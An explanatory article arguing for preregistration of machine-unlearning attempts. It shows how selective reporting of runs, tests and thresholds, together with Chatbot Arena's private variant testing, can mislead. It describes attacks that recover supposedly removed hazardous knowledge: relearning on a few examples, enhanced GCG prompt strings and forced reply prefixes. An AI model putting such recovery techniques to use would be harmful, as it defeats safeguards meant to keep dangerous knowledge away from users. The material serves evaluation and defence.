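# Preregistering unlearning attempts to prevent selective reporting of successes

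## What an unlearning attempt is and how selective reporting misleads

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. Much of the current research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge collections of text and store what they learn in billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An unlearning attempt is one run, or one planned series of runs, meant to remove specified knowledge from such a model. A developer can make many attempts and publish only the one that looks like a success, or test one attempt in many ways and publish only the test with a favorable result. Both are forms of selective reporting, which means publishing some studies or measurements and withholding others because of what they showed. Medicine and psychology address the same problem with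 preregistration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan for a study and its analysis before the results exist.

### Why developers try to make a model forget

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trace policy interest in unlearning to this right, starting around 2016, but add that how far the article applies to trained models is unsettled. Copyright is another motive, and Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, cite the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over articles in their training data. A third motive is to remove dangerous knowledge. To check whether a model has lost such knowledge, researchers test whether it has become worse at answering WMDP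 (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a widely used set of exam questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

A document can't simply be deleted from a trained model because, as Bogen and colleagues explain, no identifiable part of the parameters holds it. The clean solution is to remove the material from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large model. Even retraining doesn't guarantee what the new model will produce. In their example, a model that has never seen a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw something very like him from everything else it has learned. Nearly all unlearning methods are cheaper approximations to retraining, and someone has to judge how good the approximation is.

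### One attempt, step by step

An unlearning attempt starts from a base model, the model before unlearning. The developer then assembles a forget set, the material that the model should lose. Someone who asks for a song to be removed doesn't know which documents, among trillions of words of training text, taught the model that song. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and Khatua, 2026) compared ways of selecting the forget set. Simple text matching often produced forget sets that barely stopped the model from reproducing the work. Selecting the set with the evaluation in mind stopped it almost completely, but also damaged other content.

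The developer also needs a retain set, the material that the model should keep. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 180 papers, divides this material into close neighbours of the forget set and general world knowledge. The neighbours are usually the main concern. For a forget set about dangerous pathogens, ordinary immunology would be a neighbour.

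Next comes the method. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training nudges the parameters so that the training text becomes more probable; gradient ascent nudges them the other way on the forget set. Left alone this tends to wreck the model, so developers commonly minimise a combined quantity

$$L = L_f + \lambda L_r$$

where $L_f$ falls as the forget set becomes less probable to the model, $L_r$ falls as the model does better on the retain set (or stays closer to its old behaviour there), and $\lambda$ sets how much the second matters. The weight $\lambda$ is one of the settings, along with the size of each nudge and the number of nudges. Ren and colleagues describe gradient ascent as highly sensitive to such settings, so a developer will normally try several.

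During the run, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. An early checkpoint may still retain all the knowledge targeted for removal, and a late one may produce gibberish. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026), a study of attempts to stop models from repeating particular political narratives, found that the range of useful checkpoints between these extremes varies with the narrative and the language. Someone has to choose a checkpoint, and that choice affects the result.

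The last step is evaluation. The ideal yardstick is a retain model, trained on the retain set alone, which shows how a model behaves when it never saw the forget set. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, could use one because they worked with small models and a known list of added records. Each checkpoint had to meet several criteria at once. A test that tries to tell deleted records from records the model never saw had to score close to chance, between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's predictions on the forget set had to move at least half as far as retraining would move them, with little movement on the retain set. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 10 per cent. The combination mattered because a broken model could pass the chance test. When they varied the strength of one method over seven settings, four settings passed that test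 on average, and in all four the perplexity on retained material had risen at least twelvefold.

Most evaluations have no retain model to compare with. Qiu and colleagues note that full retraining is generally infeasible for large models and that outside auditors cannot access the training data. Evaluators commonly ask the model questions about the forget set instead and count the wrong answers.

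### Removal and suppression

When a model answers wrongly after an unlearning attempt, the knowledge may be gone, which is removal, or it may be hidden but still recoverable, which is suppression. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by which of the two they are meant to achieve, and report growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks suppression lowest on its scale and treats the highest level, forgetting that survives an adversary with full access to the parameters, as an open problem. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for models that are indistinguishable from retrained ones. Their complaint is fair, but common usage covers both removal and suppression, so a reader told only that a model "has unlearned" something can't know which happened.

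Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful answers, whereas data protection law may demand real removal. It is a problem when a developer claims removal with evidence only of suppression.

A relearning test helps to tell them apart by checking how quickly the removed knowledge returns after a small amount of further training. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from earlier work by Łucki and colleagues. After unlearning, a model answered 29.9 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. After a very small amount of further training on material outside the forget set, it answered 62.4 per cent correctly, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning. Because so little training restored the knowledge,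 it had probably never been removed.

A score that recovers after further training probably doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge, because further training can also teach. Feng and colleagues took a model that had never seen the invented authors in a popular benchmark and trained it on questions about some of them. Its score rose on questions about the others, which the training had not covered. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) shows one way around this problem, which is to give the unlearned model and a retain model identical further training and compare how their scores change. If both scores rise at the same pace, the test has detected new learning and no hidden knowledge.

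### Misleading with true statements

Take an invented developer, Larch, that wants to remove knowledge of certain pathogens from a model before release. Larch never publishes a false sentence.

In one version of the story, Larch makes twenty attempts, nineteen fail the test, and the report describes only the twentieth, giving its method, settings and passing score. Suppose none of the twenty worked and each had a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. Attempts on the same base model with the same questions will resemble one another, which lowers the figure somewhat. A reader who knows of only one attempt thinks the chance of a lucky pass was 5 per cent. Luck can affect unlearning scores, since *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*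 (2025) reports that for some methods the scores vary widely when only the random numbers used in training change.

Trying twenty versions of a method is normal engineering. A careful developer tunes on one test and then judges the chosen version on a held-out test, one that played no part in tuning the method or choosing the version. But Larch could run the held-out test on all twenty versions and publish only the one that passed. The test would no longer be held out, because Larch would have used it to choose the version, yet the report would look the same.

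In another version, Larch makes a single attempt and chooses the test after seeing the results. It gives the model multiple-choice questions, open questions, questions in a second language and a relearning test. The model passes the multiple-choice test and fails the rest. The report states the multiple-choice score accurately and presents it as the evidence of success. This is plausible, since Feng and colleagues found that a verdict can depend on the question format alone. If Larch had earlier named the relearning test as the deciding one and then swapped it without saying so, that would be outcome switching, which *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* describes as replacing planned outcomes with statistically more appealing ones. But if Larch never wrote down which test would decide, there is no switch to detect.

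Larch might instead change the success threshold. Before the run, the team agrees that the model must score 27 per cent or less on four-option questions, but it scores 33. The report states that accuracy fell from 64 to 33 per cent, "below our threshold of 35". There was only one attempt and one test, and the numbers are correct, but Larch set that threshold after the result. Thresholds are easy to move because little outside the team determines them. Gulati and Wunder fixed theirs before the runs meant to confirm their findings, and they acknowledge that their chance band is an engineering tolerance.

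No one at Larch has to be dishonest for this to happen. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* attributes the influence of results on analysis decisions to ordinary confirmation, hindsight and outcome biases. People who have seen good results on the multiple-choice test can sincerely come to believe that it was the right test all along.

### The proposal

*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three features of preregistration: researchers specify the design and analysis beforehand, post the plan where others can find it before they see any outcome, and afterwards report all the analyses they planned. They post the plan in a register, a database that holds such plans and, later, their results. The two most important parts of the plan are the primary outcome and the analysis plan. The primary outcome is the one measurement that researchers choose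 in advance to judge whether the attempt succeeded. The analysis plan states in detail, also in advance, how they will analyse the data and what counts as success.

Different parts of a preregistration would expose each of Larch's tricks. Nineteen entries without published results would show that nineteen attempts took place. A named primary outcome would reveal the swapped test, and a dated analysis plan would reveal the moved threshold. The help page *Preregistration*, on the OSF research platform, notes that even a very sparse outline can make a study discoverable and so counter the "file drawer effect", the tendency of disappointing studies to go unpublished.

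*Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs* observes that people have used "preregistration" for different kinds of document created at different times. Gulati and Wunder call their chance band preregistered but name no registry. Their code and scores are public and there is no reason to doubt them, but an outsider must take their word for the date.

Under the proposal, a developer enters every unlearning attempt and its planned evaluation in a register before the attempt runs, then enters the result, whatever it is. Nobody appears to have published such a scheme specifically for unlearning; its parts come from clinical trials, economics and the evaluation of AI systems. The scheme would still allow exploration. For example, a developer could enter a sweep over fifty settings as one planned series, provided the developer specifies in the entry how the final version will be chosen.

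### What the final model cannot show

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes the three parties usually involved in checking unlearning: the data owner who asks for removal, the provider who carries it out, and the auditor who examines the resulting model. An auditor or regulator that receives the final model and a report can put its own questions to the model. If it has the parameters, it can also run the relearning test that Larch left out, which guards against a provider choosing tests that favor its own result.

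The auditor cannot tell from the parameters how many attempts came before, how the rejected checkpoints scored, which tests Larch ran and dropped, or what threshold the plan set on the day before the run. Often the auditor also lacks the base model, so it cannot measure what changed.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that different datasets can lead to the same parameters, so nobody can prove from the finished model that a deleted record played no part in it. They argue that an audit can only establish that the developer followed a particular procedure. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds that evidence about the procedure has to be arranged in advance. A register is much weaker evidence than the cryptographic proofs and training logs these papers consider, because it records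 what the developer said it would do but can't confirm that the developer did it. Like those proofs and logs, it has to be set up before the attempt begins.

Auditors need to know about failed unlearning attempts because the available tests are partial and noisy, so the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how many attempts were made. With a perfect test, an auditor could check the released model and ignore the earlier failures. Other developers need this information too, because if a report includes only the successes, a method that worked once in twenty attempts looks the same as one that works every time.

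## How much unlearning results depend on the run and the test chosen

Larch, the invented developer, could mislead its readers only because its results varied between attempts and between tests. Published experiments give an idea of how much the results of real unlearning methods vary. Researchers have rerun a method changing only the random numbers, tried a hundred settings for one method, and put the same unlearned model through several tests. They did this openly, mostly to warn colleagues about unreliable comparisons. Their results show that a developer could report selectively, but they are not evidence that any developer has done so.

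### Rerunning the same attempt

Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial parameters and to shuffle the data. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so runs that are identical except for their seeds differ only by chance. In an unlearning experiment, chance affects both the training of the base model (through the training seed) and the unlearning run (through the unlearning seed).

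*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* separates the two. Its experiments used 75 base models of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and ran unlearning ten times on each. The task was to forget one class of picture, or one sub-class within a broader class. The main measure was forget accuracy, the percentage of new pictures of the forgotten class that the model still labels correctly.

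The training seed usually caused more of the spread. The extreme case was SSD, a method that shrinks the parameters most important to the forget set. When the task was to forget a whole class, SSD's forget accuracy varied across base models with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. But SSD has no randomness of its own when correctly programmed, so ten runs from one base model give identical results.

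A company that wants to remove pathogen knowledge from its newest model has one base model, and training 74 more would be expensive. It can only rerun the unlearning, so the smaller of the two spreads, the one across unlearning runs, is what matters for selective reporting. This spread was about 5 points for a method called UNSIR. For Random Labels, which trains the model on wrong labels for the pictures to be forgotten, it was practically zero when the target was a whole class and about 6.6 points when it was a sub-class. How much a developer can improve a reported result by rerunning therefore ranges from almost nothing to several points, depending on the method and on what it has to remove.

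An academic comparing methods on small models has more freedom, because new base models are cheap. If someone averages a score over $I$ base models with $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of that average is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

where the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to the training seed and the unlearning seed. Extra runs from the same base model shrink only the second term. To estimate UNSIR's average forget accuracy with a 95 per cent confidence interval one point wide, the formula calls for 736 base models on average, with three runs from each. Common practice is a single base model with three, five or ten runs.

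There is less evidence for language models. The same study trained five copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. It then ran each unlearning method once on each copy. The results for gradient ascent covered nearly the whole possible range for both forgetting and general ability. Five runs are too few to estimate a typical spread, and they varied the base model, which Larch couldn't do.

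Unlearning results can vary even when the seed is fixed. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, switched on gradient checkpointing, which saves memory and should not affect what the model learns. With the seed and other settings unchanged, unlearning took an entirely different course. Programming errors can have a similar effect. The original code for SSD contained a mistake that made its results depend on how the data was split into batches. In the image experiments, this alone made accuracy on retained classes vary with a standard deviation of about 6 points, so anyone using that code could have got a different result by reshuffling the data.

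### Trying other settings

Developers can also change the settings on purpose. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) built GEMMU, a benchmark for models that handle both pictures and text. The task is to make a model forget some of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits while keeping the rest. One experiment compared two methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the material to be forgotten, while KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained material. The score was accuracy on retained things minus accuracy on forgotten things, measured on held-out examples.

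In tests by Chew and colleagues, RMU came out clearly ahead at a learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters) of 0.00001, while KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min led by a wide margin. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because they used a single seed and show the results in a chart without giving figures. Even so, KL Min's change from no apparent effect to a wide lead is probably more than luck.

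Another of their examples involves only one method, IDK, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know. They used it with four learning rates to make Qwen3-VL-8B, another picture-and-text model, forget certain fruits. After eight passes through the data, only the highest learning rate had worked. The other three had left accuracy on the forget set about where it started. An accurate report of a single run could therefore make the method look effective or useless, depending on which run was reported.

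This second possibility matters because researchers can, even unintentionally, make their own method look better by tuning it carefully and running competing methods on settings that don't suit them. Five of the eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed gave every method the same settings.

Scholten and colleagues ran the largest search here. They proposed Partial Model Collapse, which trains a model on its own answers to the forget questions, each time choosing the answer least like its original one, until the original answer disappears. They compared it with six existing methods on TOFU. For a fair comparison, they tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination with five seeds, for a total of 500 runs per method on both Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the larger Gemma-3-12b-it, they ran each combination only once to limit computation,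 and left out two of the existing methods.

Scholten and colleagues averaged over the seeds, said how many runs they had made and released every configuration with their code. But a less careful team could pick the most favorable result from the same 500 runs. One run of their method on the Llama model took about 20 minutes on a single H200, a high-end AI processor, so 500 runs would occupy that processor for only about a week. Gemma took about 200 minutes per run. Runs on the largest commercial models must take far more computing time, so developers of those models will make fewer of them.

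Researchers can also choose when to stop each run. With Partial Model Collapse, the model's general ability dropped just as its answers to the forget questions collapsed, but that ability recovered soon afterwards. Reports based on two checkpoints a few passes apart could therefore differ greatly on how much unlearning damaged the model.

### What the best of many runs looks like

Each of Larch's twenty failed attempts had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so there was about a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass to report. For $n$ independent attempts, the chance is $1 - 0.95^n$.

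Now suppose the developer reports a score and not just a pass. The test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Every version of the model has a true score of 32 per cent, and the scores of individual runs follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest score among 100 such runs will on average be 27 per cent, about 2.5 standard deviations below the true score.

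| Number of runs | Chance of at least one lucky pass | Average lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 23% | 29.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 27.0% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 25.9% |

Larch's original threshold was 27 per cent. Under these assumptions, a single run would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of meeting it, but the chance that at least one of 100 runs would meet it is about 46 per cent.

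The standard deviation of 2 points is an illustration. It is within the range seen when methods were rerun in the image experiments, but nobody has measured it for a large commercial model.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption, since Larch's attempts share a base model and a set of questions. If half of the variance is common to all of them, selection still has an effect, but a smaller one. The chance of at least one pass in twenty attempts falls from 64 to about 34 per cent, and the average lowest score among 100 runs rises from 27 to about 28.5.

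The arithmetic also assumes that all settings are equally good, which the experiments above show is often false. A search through 100 settings will usually find some that work better and some that were just lucky, so the best score reflects both real improvement and luck. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much is due to each.

A lucky score can still be accurate. If the runs produce models that really differ, the one that scored 27 per cent does answer fewer of those questions correctly than the others, and the developer gains something by releasing it. Readers would still be wrong to expect the same result from the method, since a fresh run would be expected to score 32. But if the models are equally good and only the measurement varies, the chosen model is no better than the rest and will score about 32 per cent on new questions. Measurement alone can cause variation of this size.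 For a model with a true accuracy of 32 per cent, the standard error is about 1.3 points on a test of 1,300 questions, roughly the size of WMDP's biology set, and about 2.3 points on a test of 400.

A held-out test would expose a score that was only a measurement error, but readers also need to know how many runs there were to judge whether the method works reliably. Researchers have measured how much developers gain from selective reporting on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

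### One model, several verdicts

A developer limited to one run can still choose the test, and even a choice as small as how to score multiple-choice questions can change the result. Feng and colleagues took models that had been through unlearning on WMDP's biology questions, trained them a little further, and scored them in two ways. The first method shows the model a question with its four lettered options and takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The second shows the question alone and takes the answer text with the highest probability, adjusted for length. The models recovered the base model's accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, particularly those treated with NPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent.

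Łucki and colleagues found that relearning on just five examples from the retain set restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. A developer embarrassed by such a result could look for a scoring method by which less of the knowledge appears to have returned.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues compared a base model, Zephyr-7B, with two versions of it, one treated with RMU and the other with NPO. They searched for a short piece of added text that would make each model give the right answer to a WMDP question, and counted how often they found one. They used three definitions of a right answer:

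- When the right letter only had to beat the other three letters, both methods lowered the success rate slightly.
- When the right letter had to be the most probable of all the words and symbols the model could produce, both methods lowered it a great deal.
- When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate and NPO tended to raise it above that of the untouched model.

A developer using NPO could report a large success, a small success or a failure from the same model and the same set of questions.

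The form of the question matters as much as the marking. In Chew and colleagues' study, RMU cut the Qwen model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about things it was meant to forget from 88.8 to 2.5 per cent when the question showed the thing in a picture, but only from 86.3 to 83.9 per cent when the question named it in words. The model still had the knowledge but no longer linked it to the picture.

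The score of 2.5 per cent should make a reader suspicious, since a model that had never learned these facts would guess and score about 25 per cent. A threshold that only requires a low score would count this as an outstanding success, even if the facts could still be recovered. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 of the TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the unlearned model gave each option. After NPO, the correct answer was often the least probable option, especially when some option had a probability near zero. An attacker could therefore recover the fact by choosing the least probable option.

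They also tested a model trained with IDK. They drew 100 answers to each forget question and kept the one closest to the truth. These answers revealed little, because the model kept replying with some form of "I don't know." When they forced each reply to begin with "The answer is:", the replies revealed a great deal. They ran this comparison with a single seed, so the exact amounts may not hold up, but the contrast is large, and the obvious explanation is that the training had mainly changed how the replies began.

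A test can overstate the success of unlearning if it asks each question in only one wording. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrases of the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

Some tests are better than others, and Dorna and colleagues tried to find out which. They trained 30 models that had seen the forget set in some form and 30 that hadn't, then checked how well each of twelve measures told the two groups apart. ROUGE, which counts the words that a model's answer shares with the correct one, scored 0.79. This means that if one picks a model at random from each group, ROUGE gives the higher value to the one with the knowledge about 79 per cent of the time. The best measure on this check, Truth Ratio, reached 0.95. (It compares how probable the model finds correct and incorrect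 answers.)

But Truth Ratio scored only 0.43 out of 1 on a different check, which tested whether models that looked unlearned would relearn the material no faster than a retain model. A measure based on paraphrased answers scored 0.98 on that check, although it had been the worst at telling the two groups apart. Since each measure has a published result in its favour, a developer can honestly cite either one after seeing which gives the better score.

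### Tests that put the knowledge back

Tests can also understate success. A relearning test may teach the model something new, and Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about prompts. In an attack called enhanced GCG, a computer searches for a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when placed before a question. Łucki and colleagues used strings of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reached nearly 55 per cent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

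Feng and colleagues compared the amount of information in the string with the amount in the answers. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits, so correct answers to 55 per cent of 1,300 questions take about

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits.}$$

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits.}$$

There is room in the string for all the answers, so a correct reply might come from the prompt and not from the model.

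The calculation shows only that this is possible. The search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the answers to more than a thousand others could have got into the string unless some model supplied them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a string. Placing the string before the questions raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

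They take this as a sign that a prompt can carry knowledge into a model. That may be so, but the ordinary model could also have known some of the answers already and needed only the right prompt to pick the correct letter. In their own results on Enhanced GCG, accuracy with the string in place was 53.9 per cent when they marked by letter and 26.3 per cent when the model had to write the answer. At least part of the improvement from the string seems to be in skill at multiple choice.

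The results of relearning tests also depend on the format of the retraining material. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model on multiple-choice questions and another on full documents, then retrained both models on each format. Knowledge tended to return after fewer examples when the retraining material had the same format as the unlearning material. A developer could therefore make unlearning look more robust by retraining on the other format.

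Because this dispute is real, a developer can use it to justify selective reporting. If a model fails a relearning test, the developer can leave the test out on the grounds that it taught the model the answers, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise. The developer would have no reason to raise this objection if the model had passed. Comparing the model with a retain model would help settle the question, provided the developer had planned the comparison before seeing the result.

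### Combining several scores

Even when researchers publish every score, someone still has to choose how to combine them. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B and ten measures in three groups. Memorisation measures how little of the forget set the model can still reproduce. Privacy measures how closely the model resembles a retain model when an attacker tries to work out whether the forget set was in the training data. Utility measures general ability and fluency. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

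They combined the groups with a harmonic mean, an average that a single very low value drags down. Then they left out privacy and ranked the same eight models again.

| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Combined, with privacy | Combined, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
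| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 (4th) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |

GradDiff (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) came last under one rule and first under the other. This happened because it suppresses the forget set so strongly that the resulting model no longer resembles one that never saw the material, and an attacker can notice the difference.

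Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who asks for personal records to be deleted has reason to care about privacy. A developer removing instructions for making a pathogen might reasonably ignore privacy, and then GradDiff's result looks good. But the second rule oddly ranks the retain model, which is supposed to be the ideal, below GradDiff and three other methods, because the retain model can still guess parts of some answers. Either rule can be defended, but a reader should be wary of a developer who chose between them after seeing the ranking.

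### Tuning on the measure that gets reported

Before this comparison, Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 tuning trials to each method. The grid they list for GradDiff has only 20 combinations, so even an open report can leave the number of attempts slightly unclear. They chose the best version of each method by the harmonic mean of memorisation and utility. They left privacy out of the tuning because privacy measures need a retain model.

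Two of the three groups in the final score had therefore already been used to choose the versions. Privacy was the only group that had not, and five of the eight methods scored below 0.2 on it. Tuning may have inflated the scores for the other two groups, but tuning for strong forgetting also pushes a method towards forgetting too much, which damages privacy directly. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

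Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set. In ordinary machine learning, developers keep the test separate from tuning to learn how a model will do on new data. In unlearning, the developer knows exactly which records must be removed, so it is sensible to check those records repeatedly until they are gone. Dorna and colleagues say two questions remain open: which measures a developer may use for tuning, and whether those must differ from the measures used in the final ranking.

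Chew and colleagues consider it a basic mistake to test on the training material. In some cases, they found that a model was less accurate on the pictures used in unlearning than on new pictures of the same things, so testing on the training pictures made the forgetting look better than it was. None of the eight earlier benchmarks they reviewed kept training and test examples fully separate for both the forget set and the retain set. In their own benchmark, they chose settings and checkpoints using one set of examples and reported scores on another, with the same kind of measure for both.

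The disagreement is mostly about what the model has to forget. Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the training material may be good enough when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number. It isn't good enough when the target is a concept that can appear in countless forms, as hazardous knowledge clearly can. A developer who has tuned a model until it fails 400 particular questions about a pathogen has learned much less about what else the model knows about that pathogen.

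Even with an exact string, using a measure to improve a model is different from using it as evidence that the model has improved. During training, Partial Model Collapse rewards answers that share few words with the model's original answer, and Scholten and colleagues then judge success mainly by how few words the answers share with the correct one. Because the models reproduced the correct answers almost word for word before unlearning, the reward and the main test are nearly the same. The method may still work. It also did well when Scholten and colleagues forced the opening words of the reply, although they scored that test by shared words too. They acknowledge that an answer can share words with the correct one and reveal nothing, and they leave relearning tests to future work.

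## Chatbot Arena: private testing and publication of the best model variant

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, launched it in May 2023, and its operators have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Companies have tested many unreleased variants of a model on the site and published the score of only one. The site is the best-documented example of this practice among AI developers, mainly because of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025), a study that counted the hidden variants from outside. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

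### From votes to a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena counts only the votes cast before the visitor learns which models they were. The site turns these contests, called battles, into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating players' skill from who beat whom. Each AI model $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is

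$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}$$

The site's software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and rescales them into Arena Scores:

$$\text{Arena Score} = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\beta_i$$

On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of its battles against the lower-ranked model, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51 per cent.

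The calculation assumes unbiased sampling, meaning that the votes behind a score fairly represent the model's performance. A company that tests ten variants and publishes the highest scorer breaks this assumption. As with Larch's twenty attempts, the top score is partly luck, and the formula does not adjust for the nine variants the company withdrew.

Luck affects leaderboard rankings even when nobody hides results. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a "winner's curse", in which the top model's score tends to overstate its true performance. Testing variants privately and publishing only the best adds to this overstatement. Even a small addition can matter; *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing very few votes can change which models rank highest.

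### Counting the hidden variants

LMSYS (2024) had published rules for testing unreleased models. Chatbot Arena showed each model under an anonymous label and collected votes until its rating settled or the company withdrew it. The operators then sent the result to the company privately and removed the model. By the site's second anniversary, LMArena had counted more than 300 of these private tests, compared with more than 400 public models.

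The operators left private battles out of the data they released, so Singh and colleagues ran a script that visited the site between January and March 2025 and took part in 5,864 battles. In each one it asked the models who they were. (Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script barely affected the rankings.) They also collected about 500 battles from a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found these private variants:

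| Company | Main leaderboard | Additional variants on the image leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 |
| Google | 10 | 0 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 |
| xAI, Reka, Alibaba, StepFun | 1 each | 0 |

Cohere's four variants on the main leaderboard were part of the study's own experiments. Another 14 models never revealed who had made them.

A model's answers about who made it are imperfect evidence. One of Meta's variants named its maker 73 times, but seven of the 27 did so four times or fewer. Companies also build on one another's models, and Nvidia's two variants called themselves "Llama Nemotron" after Meta's Llama. The count could therefore be slightly wrong. The study also covered the period before Meta released Llama 4, when Meta may have been testing more variants than usual. Still, the operators confirmed in a reply quoted by the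 press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* that they had helped Meta with private testing for Llama 4. They also didn't dispute the figure of 27 in their published list of errors in the study.

The practice probably began before 2025. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model regained first place for Google the next day. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a company could do this without testing several variants at once.

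After the private tests, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the public leaderboard in second place, but the ranked model was not the version Meta had released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was a custom version tuned to human preference. Readers therefore did not know how many variants Meta had chosen from or which model had earned the score.

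### How much the best variant gains

Singh and colleagues first estimated the gain by simulation. For each number of variants from 1 to 50, they drew the variants' true scores from a bell curve centred on 1200, kept the highest, and repeated this 100 times. With ten variants, the best score was about 100 points above the average. In another simulation, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival because it could choose among several variants while the rival submitted one.

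The figure of 100 points deserves little weight because it depends almost entirely on how widely the simulated variants differ, and Singh and colleagues had to choose that spread. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Their appendix describes the same simulation as giving a gain of 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27.

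The operators made the same objection in *Feedback on Figure 7* and added that the simulation does not separate real differences between variants from luck in the votes. They regard finding the better model as part of a leaderboard's purpose. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they estimated the gain from luck alone at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

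On luck alone, the two sides are closer than their headline figures suggest. By Singh and colleagues' formula, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of

$$\frac{347.4}{\sqrt{3000}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points.}$$

The best of 50 identical variants would then score about 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues give 17.7, using an approximation that overestimates the effect. If the variants' true scores also differed with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would score about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points would reflect a better model and 4 would be luck. The operators are therefore right that most of a large gain would be real. The ranking could still mislead readers, since it would compare one company's best of 50 with another company's only submission.

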